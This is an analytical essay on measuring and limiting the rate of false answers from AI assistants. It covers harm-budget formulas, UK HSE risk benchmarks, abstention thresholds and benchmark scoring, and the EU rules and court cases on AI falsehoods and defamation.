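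Faster sampling does not make the grader more accurate, and when failures are rare, its false alarms can still far outnumber the real errors. The estimate would also miss errors too subtle for the grader to detect, and these may be the ones most likely to mislead readers.

Testing only one wording of a question can also hide failures, if factual questions are as sensitive to rewording as the harmful requests in Angell and colleagues' tests. Suppose people ask a question in 25 equally common ways, and the assistant fails once in a million times on 24 of them and once in a hundred times on the other. The average failure rate is about one in 2,500, but a tester who picked one wording at random would have a 96% chance of picking one of the 24, which would make the risk look 400 times smaller than it is.

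Importance sampling could also estimate the average harm per answer, though none of these papers uses it that way. This would mean replacing h(x) in the formula with the expected harm from answer x, which is its uptake multiplied by its severity. Researchers could measure uptake by showing people a selection of the false answers, and could ask specialists to judge severity. Unlike multiplying separate averages, this method would account for any tendency of more likely errors to be more or less persuasive.

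A developer could try this on the real questions that Deployment Simulation already samples. Angell and colleagues needed only about 500 answers per question to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000, so 10,000 questions would require five million answers, which is feasible for a company that handles billions of messages a day. But a random sample of 10,000 questions could miss a rare type of question entirely, and sampling more answers to the same questions would not show how the assistant handles that type.

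## Ways of choosing an acceptable error rate

An estimated error rate doesn't show whether an assistant is good enough to release. A rate of 1% might be acceptable for museum opening years but far too high for drug doses. Developers or regulators could set a limit in at least four ways: capping the total harm, capping the risk to each person, requiring the assistant to do no worse than what people would otherwise use, or requiring improvements until further ones cost too much.

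A hypothetical example shows how much these rules differ. An assistant gives a billion answers a day, and 40% of its false answers create a false belief, which is within the range that experiments suggest for readers who know little about a subject. One false belief in 10,000 leads to a serious harm, such as an injury or the loss of someone's savings. At an error rate of 1%, the assistant gives 10 million false answers a day, which create 4 million false beliefs and lead to 400 serious harms.

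### A cap on total harm

A harm budget, B, is the most harm that a developer or regulator will allow over some period. Setting the harm formula equal to B and solving for the error rate gives:

p = B ÷ (N × u × s)

If the budget is four serious harms a day, p is 4 ÷ (1 billion × 0.4 × 0.0001), or 0.01%. The assistant could give one false answer in 10,000, a hundredth of the rate in the original case.

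B is a moral and political choice, so the formula can't determine it. The result also depends heavily on uptake and severity. This table gives the highest error rate that keeps serious harms to four a day.

| Severity (s) | u = 0.1 | u = 0.4 | u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One serious harm per 1,000 false beliefs | 0.004% | 0.001% | 0.0008% |
| One per 10,000 | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.008% |
| One per million | 4% | 1% | 0.8% |

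The limit varies by a factor of five across the plausible range for uptake, but the estimate of severity (s) could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Better evidence on severity would therefore help determine the limit more than another experiment on uptake would. Until that evidence exists, a developer can justify a lenient limit by assuming that false beliefs seldom do harm, so any published limit should include the value of s used to calculate it.

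A single limit for all subjects is also wasteful. Suppose that 990 million of the answers are on everyday subjects, where one false belief in a million does serious harm, and the other 10 million are on urgent medical questions, where one false belief in 100 does.

| Error rate | Serious harms a day, everyday subjects | Serious harms a day, urgent medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% on both | 4 | 400 |
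| 0.01% on both | 0.04 | 4 |
| 0.5% on everyday subjects, 0.005% on medical questions | 2 | 2 |

The error rates in the last two rows cause about the same total harm, so by halving the medical error rate, the developer could allow fifty times as many errors on everything else. A developer should keep shifting effort toward whichever subject offers the largest reduction in harm per dollar.

### A cap on the risk to each person

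Another rule limits the risk to an individual user. If a person receives n answers a year and R is the highest acceptable yearly risk, then:

p = R ÷ (n × u × s)

This limit does not depend on the total number of answers, so it stays the same when more people sign up. Suppose 200 million people each receive five of the billion daily answers. At an error rate of 1%, the average user has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of serious harm each year.

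The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, has published benchmarks for the risk of death. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from 2001, sets these guideline boundaries:

| Yearly risk of death | HSE's view |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers | Unacceptable, with rare exceptions |
| Above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk | Unacceptable, with rare exceptions |
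| Below 1 in a million for anyone | Broadly acceptable |

People may tolerate a risk between these boundaries for its benefits, provided that whoever creates the risk keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE stated in June 2025 that it was republishing this framework and did not intend to change its principles.

To apply the benchmarks, suppose one in 100 of the assistant's serious harms is fatal. At an error rate of 1%, the average user's yearly risk of death would be 1 in 137,000, far below the 1 in 10,000 limit, but about 1,460 people would die each year. The average user's risk wouldn't reach the limit until the error rate was nearly 14%, when 20,000 people would die each year. An error rate of 0.14% would reduce the risk to one in a million but still cause 200 deaths a year.

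Average risk also understates the risk to people who rely on the assistant most. HSE's guidance for hazardous sites, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, considers the risk to hypothetical people at greatest risk. Someone nursing a sick relative might ask one urgent medical question every day. At a 1% error rate and the severity assumed for such questions, this person's chance of serious harm is 1 in 68 a year, twenty times the average user's. A per-person cap that protected this user would be much stricter than one calculated for the average user.

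### Individual and societal risk

Regulators know that a low risk to each person can add up to an unacceptable total. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) notes that after a railway disaster, the public may reject a risk that was small for every passenger. In the late 1990s, gas accidents killed about one person in 1.5 million each year, which HSE would normally regard as broadly acceptable. HSE still took enforcement action because some of the deaths occurred where landlords had skipped cheap safety checks. After four young people died canoeing at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licensing for adventure activities, even though few people had died in them before.

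HSE therefore has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. An accident killing exactly 50 people at that frequency would cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year. If the risk were spread evenly over 10,000 neighbors, each would have a one-in-a-million chance of being killed each year, which would be on the edge of broadly acceptable if the deaths came one at a time.

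This criterion does not fit AI assistants well. The 400 daily harms in the example happen in different homes and for different reasons, and none would count as a disaster on its own. The closest equivalent to an explosion is an assistant making the same error with many people, such as telling everyone in a flooded town that the water is safe to drink. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid even for burst dams or crowd crushes, because it was based on a judgment about one group of industrial sites, at Canvey Island on the Thames.

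Physical accidents are also easier to count than harms from false answers. Employers and officials record fatal accidents at work, so HSE could report that they killed one construction worker in 21,438 in 1999–2000. When someone delays seeing a doctor because of a false answer, usually no record connects the delay to the answer. A regulator who set a limit of four serious harms a day might never find out whether a company had kept to it.

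Consent also differs between assistants and chemical plants. An assistant's user chooses to ask a question and usually benefits from the answer, while people who live beside a chemical plant may get little from it. This is a reason to tolerate somewhat more risk for users than for the plant's neighbors. It doesn't apply to a child whose parent gets the wrong dose from the assistant, or to a user who doesn't know how often the assistant is wrong.

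### Doing no worse than the alternative

A third rule permits any error rate at which the assistant does no net harm. Using the earlier notation, b is the share of people who would have been wrong without the assistant, and c is the share of those whom a correct answer puts right. If the false beliefs it prevents would have been as harmful as those it creates, the assistant breaks even when:

p = (b × c) ÷ (u + b × c)

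Suppose that 5% of people would be wrong without the assistant, and that its correct answers would set half of them right. At an error rate of 5.9%, the assistant would cause as many serious harms as it prevents. At 1%, it would cause 400 a day and prevent about 2,500.

This is a sensible minimum requirement, and the trials comparing assistants with web search show that an assistant might not meet it. But it is too weak as the only rule. At 5.9%, the assistant would cause about 2,350 serious harms a day, and its developer would have no duty to prevent any of them, however easily it could do so.

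The limit also depends on how well people would do without the assistant. For a tax deadline that 99% of people would have found anyway, the break-even rate is 1.2%. If assistants drew so many readers away from good websites that those sites closed, b would rise and the limit for assistants would become more lenient. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline at a past date, or by comparing each assistant with the best available alternative.

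### Reducing errors until the cost is too high

British safety law has a different test for risks in the tolerable region. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the court decided that an employer may omit a practicable safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. An employer must therefore still take a measure that costs slightly more than the harm it prevents.

HSE has no formula for "grossly disproportionate" but lists some rules of thumb. For risks to workers, a measure can cost up to three times its benefits before it becomes unreasonable. For risks to the public, the factor is two when the risk is low and ten when it is high.

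The table applies this test to the assistant, valuing each serious harm at $100,000. The costs are invented.

| Cut in the error rate | Serious harms avoided a day | Value of avoiding them | Cost a day | Cost ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.1% | 360 | $36 million | $5 million | 0.14 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 36 | $3.6 million | $10 million | 2.8 |
| 0.01% to 0.001% | 3.6 | $0.36 million | $20 million | 56 |

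The developer must make the first cut, to an error rate of 0.1%, and can refuse the third. The second cut, to 0.01%, is required if the factor is ten but not if it is two. Which of these two rates is acceptable therefore depends on how serious the regulator considers the risk.

HSE doesn't let a company rely on a cost-benefit calculation alone, or use one to undermine established good practice. Under the same rule, if web search halves an assistant's errors and all competitors provide it, a developer could not use such a calculation to justify switching search off. This rule prevents some abuse, because the developer usually supplies the cost estimates and has an incentive to make them high.

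A pure cost test would also permit any amount of harm if every improvement were expensive enough. HSE avoids this by combining the test with a limit on risk. Above the limit, an activity must normally stop whatever its benefits, and below it the cost test applies. A similar combination would suit AI assistants better than any one of the four rules. The baseline and a per-person cap could rule out assistants that are plainly too unreliable, and the cost test could require further improvement from the rest.

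### Whether a total cap penalizes popularity

The four rules differ in how the permitted error rate changes when an assistant gains users. The table shows the highest error rate each rule permits in the example, before and after the number of people using the assistant in the same way doubles.

| Rule | 200 million users | 400 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Four serious harms a day in total | 0.01% | 0.005% |
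| One-in-a-million yearly risk of death for the average user | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| No worse than the alternative | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Cost test with a factor of two | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Cost test with a factor of ten | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The total cap seems unfair to a successful company. A small competitor with a million answers a day could be wrong 10% of the time and still cause only four serious harms a day. If the cap forced the large assistant to close and a thousand such competitors replaced it, serious harms would rise to 4,000 a day, even though every company complied with the cap.

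Defenders of the cap can reply that twice as many people are harmed, and that this matters even if the company's success caused the increase. Large companies can also spread the cost of a fix over more users. In the table, the cost test with a factor of two becomes stricter because the $10 million improvement now prevents 72 serious harms a day instead of 36. This assumes that the improvement costs the same however many people use the assistant, which is more likely for retraining a model than for running extra checks on every answer.

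The reply justifies expecting more of a widely used assistant, but not giving every company a separate harm budget of the same size. A regulator could instead set one budget for the whole market and convert it into an error rate that applies to every company, or it could treat a high total as grounds for closer inspection rather than an automatic ban. Either approach would avoid driving people toward less accurate services.

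### Tiny chances and large numbers

At an error rate of 0.01%, each answer in the example has a 1 in 250 million chance of causing a serious harm. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in a short letter, Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, against treating a risk as too small to matter without considering how many people it could harm. He accepted that someone might reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million risk of accidentally causing a single death. But a nuclear engineer should certainly think about the same chance of killing a million people, because the large number of possible deaths roughly cancels out the small chance.

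Parfit's other example of why tiny chances shouldn't be ignored was voting. If one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and the better candidate would benefit 200 million people, the expected benefit of voting is twice the average benefit per person.

The argument is even stronger for a developer, who sets one error rate for a billion answers. If those answers cause an average of four serious harms a day, the chance of at least one on any given day is 98%, even though the chance from any single answer is tiny.

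Parfit distinguished tiny chances from tiny effects. A tiny chance of a grave harm is still a chance, but some people think that an effect too small to notice is no effect at all. Parfit disagreed, concluding that it is wrong to ignore such effects when they reach large numbers of people. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepted this conclusion but considered his arguments for it highly questionable, including an inference from the claim that pain can lessen by an amount too small to notice. The dispute matters for trivial errors, since someone who is wrong about a museum's opening year may never be worse off, but the case for preventing rare, grave errors doesn't depend on it.

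### Protecting everyone or protecting the vulnerable

In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose separated the question of why one person becomes ill from the question of why a population has so much illness. A "high-risk" approach finds and protects susceptible people, while a population approach lowers the risk for everyone. Rose explained that small risks matter in public health because many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk, although each person at small risk gains little from prevention.

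Suppose that 10 million vulnerable users each have a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of serious harm from an assistant, and 190 million others each have a 1 in 50,000 risk. Each year, the vulnerable users would suffer 1,000 harms and the others would suffer 3,800. Protecting every vulnerable user completely would prevent about a fifth of the total, while halving everyone's risk would prevent half. But if the vulnerable users' risk were 1 in 1,000, they would suffer 10,000 of the 13,800 harms, and protecting them completely would prevent more harm than halving everyone's risk. The better approach depends on how concentrated the harm is among vulnerable users, which nobody has measured well for AI assistants.

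Rose also explained why a risk that everyone shares is hard to detect. Soft water may contribute to heart disease, but everyone in Scotland drinks soft water, so comparing sick and healthy Scots would not reveal it. The comparison would show only what makes some people more susceptible. Similarly, if nearly everyone used assistants with the same errors, comparing users who came to harm with users who didn't might suggest that carelessness was the problem. Researchers would need to compare populations or periods with different error rates.

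### Whether many trivial harms can outweigh a grave one

A harm budget assumes that harms to different people can be added. The philosopher John Taurek doubted this. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* sets out his best-known example, in which there is enough of a drug to save either five people or one person, David, who needs all of it. Most people would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an equal chance of survival.

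Taurek's concern for equal chances is a weaker objection to an error limit, because developers set the limit before anyone knows who will be harmed. Suppose the six people in his example agreed on a rule before learning which of them would be David. Saving the five would give each person a 5 in 6 chance of survival, while a coin toss would give each a 1 in 2 chance, so everyone would have reason to prefer saving the five. This reply is weaker when some groups already know that they face more of the errors.

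Adding trivial harms to grave ones is harder to justify. If a wrong opening year costs a reader one cent, 10 million such mistakes cost $100,000, the same as one serious harm in the earlier table. Many people would deny that any number of wrong opening years could be as bad as one serious injury.

People who think many small benefits can together outweigh a grave harm can point to ordinary behavior. People drive to a shop for a minor treat and accept a tiny risk of dying on the way. If 10 million people each accept a 1 in 10 million risk, one of them dies on average. If each trip is reasonable, 10 million small pleasures seem to be worth one death. But each driver takes the risk for their own benefit, while an assistant's grave errors may harm someone who gained nothing from the convenience. The argument therefore supports trade-offs within one person's life better than trade-offs between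 people.

A developer can avoid much of the dispute by setting separate limits for trivial and grave harms, so that reducing one can't justify increasing the other. The dispute returns when the same engineers could work on either. In that case, giving priority to grave harms seems right, partly because the one-cent figure is a guess, and multiplying it by 10 million gives a very uncertain total.

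### From a limit to a rule for answering

An assistant can reduce its errors by declining to answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues proposed telling a model to answer only if its chance of being right is above some threshold t. A test can reward this behavior by subtracting points for wrong answers, as in the nine-point example described earlier. With one point for a right answer, none for declining and a penalty of k points for a wrong answer, answering pays on average when the chance of being right is above k ÷ (1 + k). The penalty that matches a threshold t is therefore:

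k = t ÷ (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75%, 9 for 90% and 99 for 99%. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Ideally, k would equal the expected harm from a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. Kalai and colleagues considered this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the product and the user. That is true of exact values, but a developer could set rough ones by subject. With serious harms again valued at $100,000, a wrong answer to an urgent medical question in the example causes $400 of harm on average. If a right answer is worth $4, k is 100 and the threshold is about 99%. For everyday subjects, a wrong answer causes 4 cents of harm on average. If a right answer is also worth 4 cents, k is 1 and the threshold is 50%.

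The threshold t applies to the least certain answer the assistant may give, so its average error rate will be lower than 1 − t. Suppose an assistant accurately judges its chance of being right, which is 99.99% on 90% of questions, 99% on another 6%, 90% on 3% and 50% on the last 1%.

| Least certain answers it gives | Questions it declines | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Right answers lost per wrong answer avoided, compared with the row above |
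|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0.87% | |
| 90% | 1% | 0.37% | 1 |
| 99% | 4% | 0.07% | 9 |
| 99.99% | 10% | 0.009% | 99 |

To meet the cap of four serious harms a day, this assistant would have to decline one question in ten, or 100 million a day. The last step alone would leave 60 million questions unanswered, 59.4 million of which the assistant would have answered correctly. In return, it would avoid 600,000 wrong answers and 24 serious harms.

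The people it turned away would still want answers. If 5% of them would hold a false belief without the assistant, as in the baseline example, the last step would leave the public with about 1.2 million more false beliefs a day and about 125 additional serious harms. The total cap would reflect only the 24 harms avoided, because it covers harms the assistant causes but not those it prevents. The baseline rule, applied to each question separately, gives a threshold of about 94%, so this assistant should answer the questions on which it is 99% sure and decline those on which it is 90% sure.

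Instead of answering confidently or declining, an assistant can leave out a doubtful detail, ask what the user means, or say that it is unsure and name a better source. These responses keep some of the value of an answer, though their effect on what people believe depends on the wording.

Thresholds work only if the assistant's confidence is accurate. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, models systematically overestimate how likely they are to be right. If the example's 99% group were right only 90% of the time, it would contain ten times as many errors as expected. Developers can correct for overconfidence by checking answers at each confidence level, but by the rule of three, confirming a 99.99% level requires checking about 30,000 answers and finding no errors.

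### Tests that never reward abstention

Most tests don't reward a model for withholding answers below a confidence threshold. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its scoring guide may rank "I don't know" below a helpful-looking answer that contains factual errors. When wrong answers carry no penalty, a model scores best with a threshold of zero, which means always guessing. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so their products also guess when unsure.

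An experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can block a useful safeguard. Four models answered every SimpleQA question twice, and each declined to answer if it judged its own two answers inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right without the check | Right with it | Wrong without the check | Wrong with it |
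|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would reject it. All four models scored higher with the check when the scoring subtracted one point per error.

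The researchers also told the models how they would be scored. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models without the check scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. These models are about a year old and the questions are unusually hard, so the result is better evidence of overconfidence than of how current assistants perform on ordinary questions.

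Stating the penalty for errors can also help show whether a model's low accuracy comes from a lack of knowledge or from caution. Under the usual instructions, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 20.6% for o4-mini, which almost never declined to answer. When both models were told that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed too, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

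Real users rarely tell an assistant how serious a mistake would be. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, therefore applies a four-point penalty for wrong answers without telling the systems. The penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%. Keeping it hidden lets the study measure how readily each product declines to answer as its developer has configured it. This is more relevant to enforcing an error limit than a test that announces the penalty, because a model that could be cautious if asked is of little help to users who don't know to ask.

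### Negligent falsehoods

All the limits so far apply to large numbers of answers. *Truthful AI*, by Evans and colleagues, proposes a standard for individual statements. A "negligent falsehood" is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, when the AI system could feasibly have determined this. Whether a statement is negligent depends on the information the system had, how well AI of the time could understand the subject, and the standard of evidence expected in that field. The system's reason for making the statement doesn't matter, so nobody has to prove an intention to deceive.

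The acceptable chance of falsehood can vary with context. Users may want a stricter standard for legal information than for television recommendations. The threshold rule allows for this because t can be set differently in each context. Tolerating at most a 1% chance of falsehood corresponds to t = 0.99. Even a statement that is more likely true than false could be unacceptable if the assistant expressed much more confidence than it should have.

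An assistant can meet a rate limit and still commit negligent falsehoods. If one in 10,000 of its answers is false, and half of the false answers contradict a page it had already retrieved, it meets the 0.01% cap even though the developer could reasonably have prevented half the errors. An assistant might also far exceed a harm budget without being negligent, for example by repeating to millions of people a wrong tax deadline published on a government website.

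The standard also assigns responsibility more precisely than an error rate does. Evans and colleagues would hold the developer responsible if it built a system that did not reliably aim at the truth, and the person or company directing the system if their instructions caused the falsehood. If the system was misled by a source it had good reason to trust, they would probably not penalize anyone.

"Feasible" is hard to apply in this definition because almost any mistake looks avoidable once someone has found the correct answer, while a developer will tend to say its own mistakes were unavoidable. A practical test would be whether other current assistants usually answer correctly when given the same question and sources. The standard would rise as the technology improved, without anyone having to revise a number. But it would excuse errors that all assistants share, which can mislead the most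 people at once, so a regulator would still need a limit on total harm to cover them.

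## What law and company policy require at present

As of December 2026, no law, regulator or leading developer appears to have set a numerical limit on how often a general assistant may state falsehoods. The closest rule is a 2024 Chinese technical standard, which requires providers of generative AI to test a model on at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. But the test covers 31 kinds of risk, from inciting subversion to discrimination. It treats inaccuracy as a risk mainly in specialized services such as medical information, so a chatbot could pass and still get most tax deadlines wrong.

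Company promises are vaguer. Google says it works to ensure that "the overwhelming majority of responses" in AI Overviews are accurate, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). The 91% accuracy rate that Oumi measured would probably fit that description, and a rate of 80% might too.

### EU duties on systemic risk

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. The Act's preamble lists the spread of false content as an example of systemic risk, so these duties could cover widespread false belief. However, the Act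 sets no error rate above which the risk is unacceptable.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons (chemical, biological and nuclear), cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and "harmful manipulation". The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of the behavior or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting.

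The word "strategic" seems to exclude accidental errors. An assistant that persuaded millions of voters to change their opinions could qualify, but one that accidentally gave them the wrong voting deadline probably would not. Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four the code names, and the code includes a tendency to hallucinate among the model traits they should consider. A developer could therefore conclude that its model's errors pose a systemic risk, but the code leaves that judgment largely to the developer.

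The EU's Digital Services Act requires search engines and platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their foreseeable negative effects on elections, public health and other public interests, whether or not anyone intended them. The European Commission has designated Google Search, including its AI Overviews, as one of these services. In March 2024 the Commission asked Google and other companies how they were handling the risks of generative AI, including hallucinations. A separate chatbot has these duties only if the Commission designates it. The Act does not set a maximum error rate.

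### False statements about individuals

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase wrong data. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb cited this rule in a complaint to Norway's regulator. ChatGPT had told a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. The false story included correct details about his home town and the number of his children. A newer version of ChatGPT that searched the web no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false data might remain inside the model.

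In an earlier complaint, from 2024, noyb objected that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI said it could not correct the error. In May of that year, a task force of European data-protection authorities wrote that warning users about possible mistakes is useful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. This is stricter than some American courts' view of warnings. But the principle covers only data about living people, so it does not help someone who receives a wrong dose or a company that an assistant has accused of fraud.

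### Lawsuits over individual false answers

People and companies have also sued over particular statements.

| Case | False statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | A passenger could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket | Passenger won, February 2024 |
| Walters v. OpenAI | A lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzlement | OpenAI won, May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | An activist took part in the January 6 attack on the US Capitol | Settled in 2025 |
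| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Minnesota's attorney general had sued a solar company | January 2026 ruling only on which court should hear the case |
| Two publishers v. Google (Munich) | The publishers were known for scams | Temporary injunction, May 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Google | The same activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Court refused to dismiss the case, July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | A former FBI operative was serving a life sentence for murder | Court let part of the case proceed, September 2026 |

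The Air Canada case is the simplest because the person who received the false answer was also the person it harmed. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia had to decide whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Jake Moffatt, the customer, had to show reliance on the chatbot's answer, and a screenshot of the conversation helped. The correct rule was elsewhere on the airline's website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

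In a defamation case, the injured person is usually not the reader, so courts have to consider how other people understood the statement. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit, and it falsely named Mark Walters as the defendant accused of embezzlement. The Georgia court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the statement as fact, and that Riehl himself had not. He had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and he soon established that the accusation was false. Belief uptake in the harm formula was therefore zero for the only known reader.

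In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) noted that Delaware law doesn't require proof that anyone believed a defamatory statement. It is enough that a reader would understand it as defamatory. Adams also declined to give Google's warnings any weight yet, because the record didn't establish which warnings had appeared to which users.

The ruling is weak evidence of who will win, because at this stage Delaware courts ask only whether a claim is possible. Starbuck alleges that Google's own AI said it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was relying on the output of an AI that he says habitually makes false statements. Adams accepted that the figure might be true, but chatbots are an unreliable source on their own usage, and Starbuck will need better evidence later. As a public figure, he must also prove that the people responsible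 at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. He says he sent Google's legal department two notices before the AI made the 22 statements he is suing over.

Starbuck's earlier case against Meta produced no comparable ruling. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) says he dropped it, while The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) describes it as settled.

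Wolf River Electric, the solar company, may have better evidence that people believed the false statement. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that Google's search box suggested searches about a Wolf River lawsuit when there was none, and that an AI-written answer then listed the company among firms the state had sued over hidden fees. The company says customers cancelled contracts after reading such results, and it told Google that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that a federal judge decided only that Google had tried too late to move the case out of state court. The judge did not consider warnings or whether people believed the statement.

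### Rulings on AI search summaries

The most far-reaching decision on Google's AI Overviews comes from a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026). Two publishers complained that overviews tied them to subscription traps and to disreputable firms they had no connection to. None of the linked pages made that connection. German courts usually hold a search engine liable for other people's content only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich court held that this protection did not apply and treated the overviews as Google's own statements, because Google's AI had organized the material in its own words and added new claims.

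Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. LG München I replied that a false statement doesn't become lawful because a reader could discover that it is false. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. The overviews in evidence did not indicate that they might be unreliable, and the court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The publishers did not have to prove that anyone had believed the claims.

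The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. By then, Google's overview had changed and warned readers not to confuse one of the publishers with a dubious firm, but the court still issued the order because the old text might return. Techdirt reports that Google plans to appeal.

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (2026), Vetrugno sees German courts converging on this position and cites similar reasoning in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. A Berlin ruling four days after the Munich one suggests that the principle has limits. In that case, described in SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a perfume company objected to AI texts that recommended cheaper imitations of its scents. The court found that Google had not used the trademarks in its own advertising, partly because the texts stayed close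 to the search results and linked each statement to a result. Trademark and defamation law apply different tests, but an overview that invents a claim is clearly riskier for Google than one that repeats a source.

In Keene's case, Google has argued that the disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking AI Overviews as fact, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). The American court treated it as disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Keene alleges in his amended complaint that Google privately apologized in 2025 and that false statements about him continued until late September 2026. These allegations are unproven.

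If courts accepted Google's argument, other companies could also avoid liability by posting a notice that hardly reduced the harm, because experiments have found little evidence that general notices make people less likely to believe particular errors. A warning deserves more weight when there is evidence that readers saw it and doubted the answer, as Riehl did.

### Harms that lawsuits miss

Even a strict liability rule would leave most small harms alone. Suppose an assistant misstates a refund rule and costs a million people $5 each. The total harm is $5 million, but hardly anyone would sue over $5. If one person in 10,000 recovered the money, the developer would pay $500. A fix costing $1 million would be well worth making for the public and a bad investment for the developer. In general:

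Expected liability = total harm × share of the harm for which victims recover damages

That share is probably small for ordinary errors. People who still believe a false answer don't know they have a claim, and those who discover the mistake may not remember where they read it. Moffatt found out because the airline refused the refund. A class action lets many people sue together, but it is hard to organize when each received a differently worded answer and some ignored it.

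Defamation law covers an even narrower set of errors, those that harm someone's reputation. It doesn't cover a wrong dose or tax deadline. People who sue for defamation also have an unusual reason to look for errors, because the errors are about them. A developer can respond by blocking false statements about the people who complain, which helps them but barely changes the overall error rate.

Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not seem to protect American developers from liability for text their own AI generates. *Can AI Libel You*, by Volokh and Bambauer, examines why the law does not cover such text.

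A new EU directive on defective products could help people who are physically injured to claim compensation. It covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and claimants do not have to prove negligence. It is less certain whether the directive covers false answers. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Courts will have to decide whether to treat an assistant's false answer as a software defect or as bad advice like the column's.

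### A proposed duty to tell the truth

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a broader remedy in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024). They are concerned with "careless speech", their term for confident, plausible answers that contain subtle inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. A single answer may do little damage, but they argue that the effects accumulate and degrade the knowledge that science, education and democracy depend on.

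"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) reviews European law and finds only limited duties to tell the truth, mostly for particular professions and sectors. The paper proposes a new duty for companies that provide language models. They would have to reduce "careless speech", meaning plausible and confident output that is inaccurate or misleading, and bring their models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes. The main advantage over lawsuits is that the duty would fall on the company that designs the system, so nobody would have to show that a particular reader had suffered a loss.

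Part of their argument rests on a 2013 decision in which Germany's highest civil court held that Google could be responsible for defamatory search suggestions. The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) considered the same decision and thought that AI Overviews went well beyond search suggestions, since they give a full answer instead of suggesting a question. This reasoning supports holding companies responsible for identifiable false claims, but it falls far short of a general duty to tell the truth.

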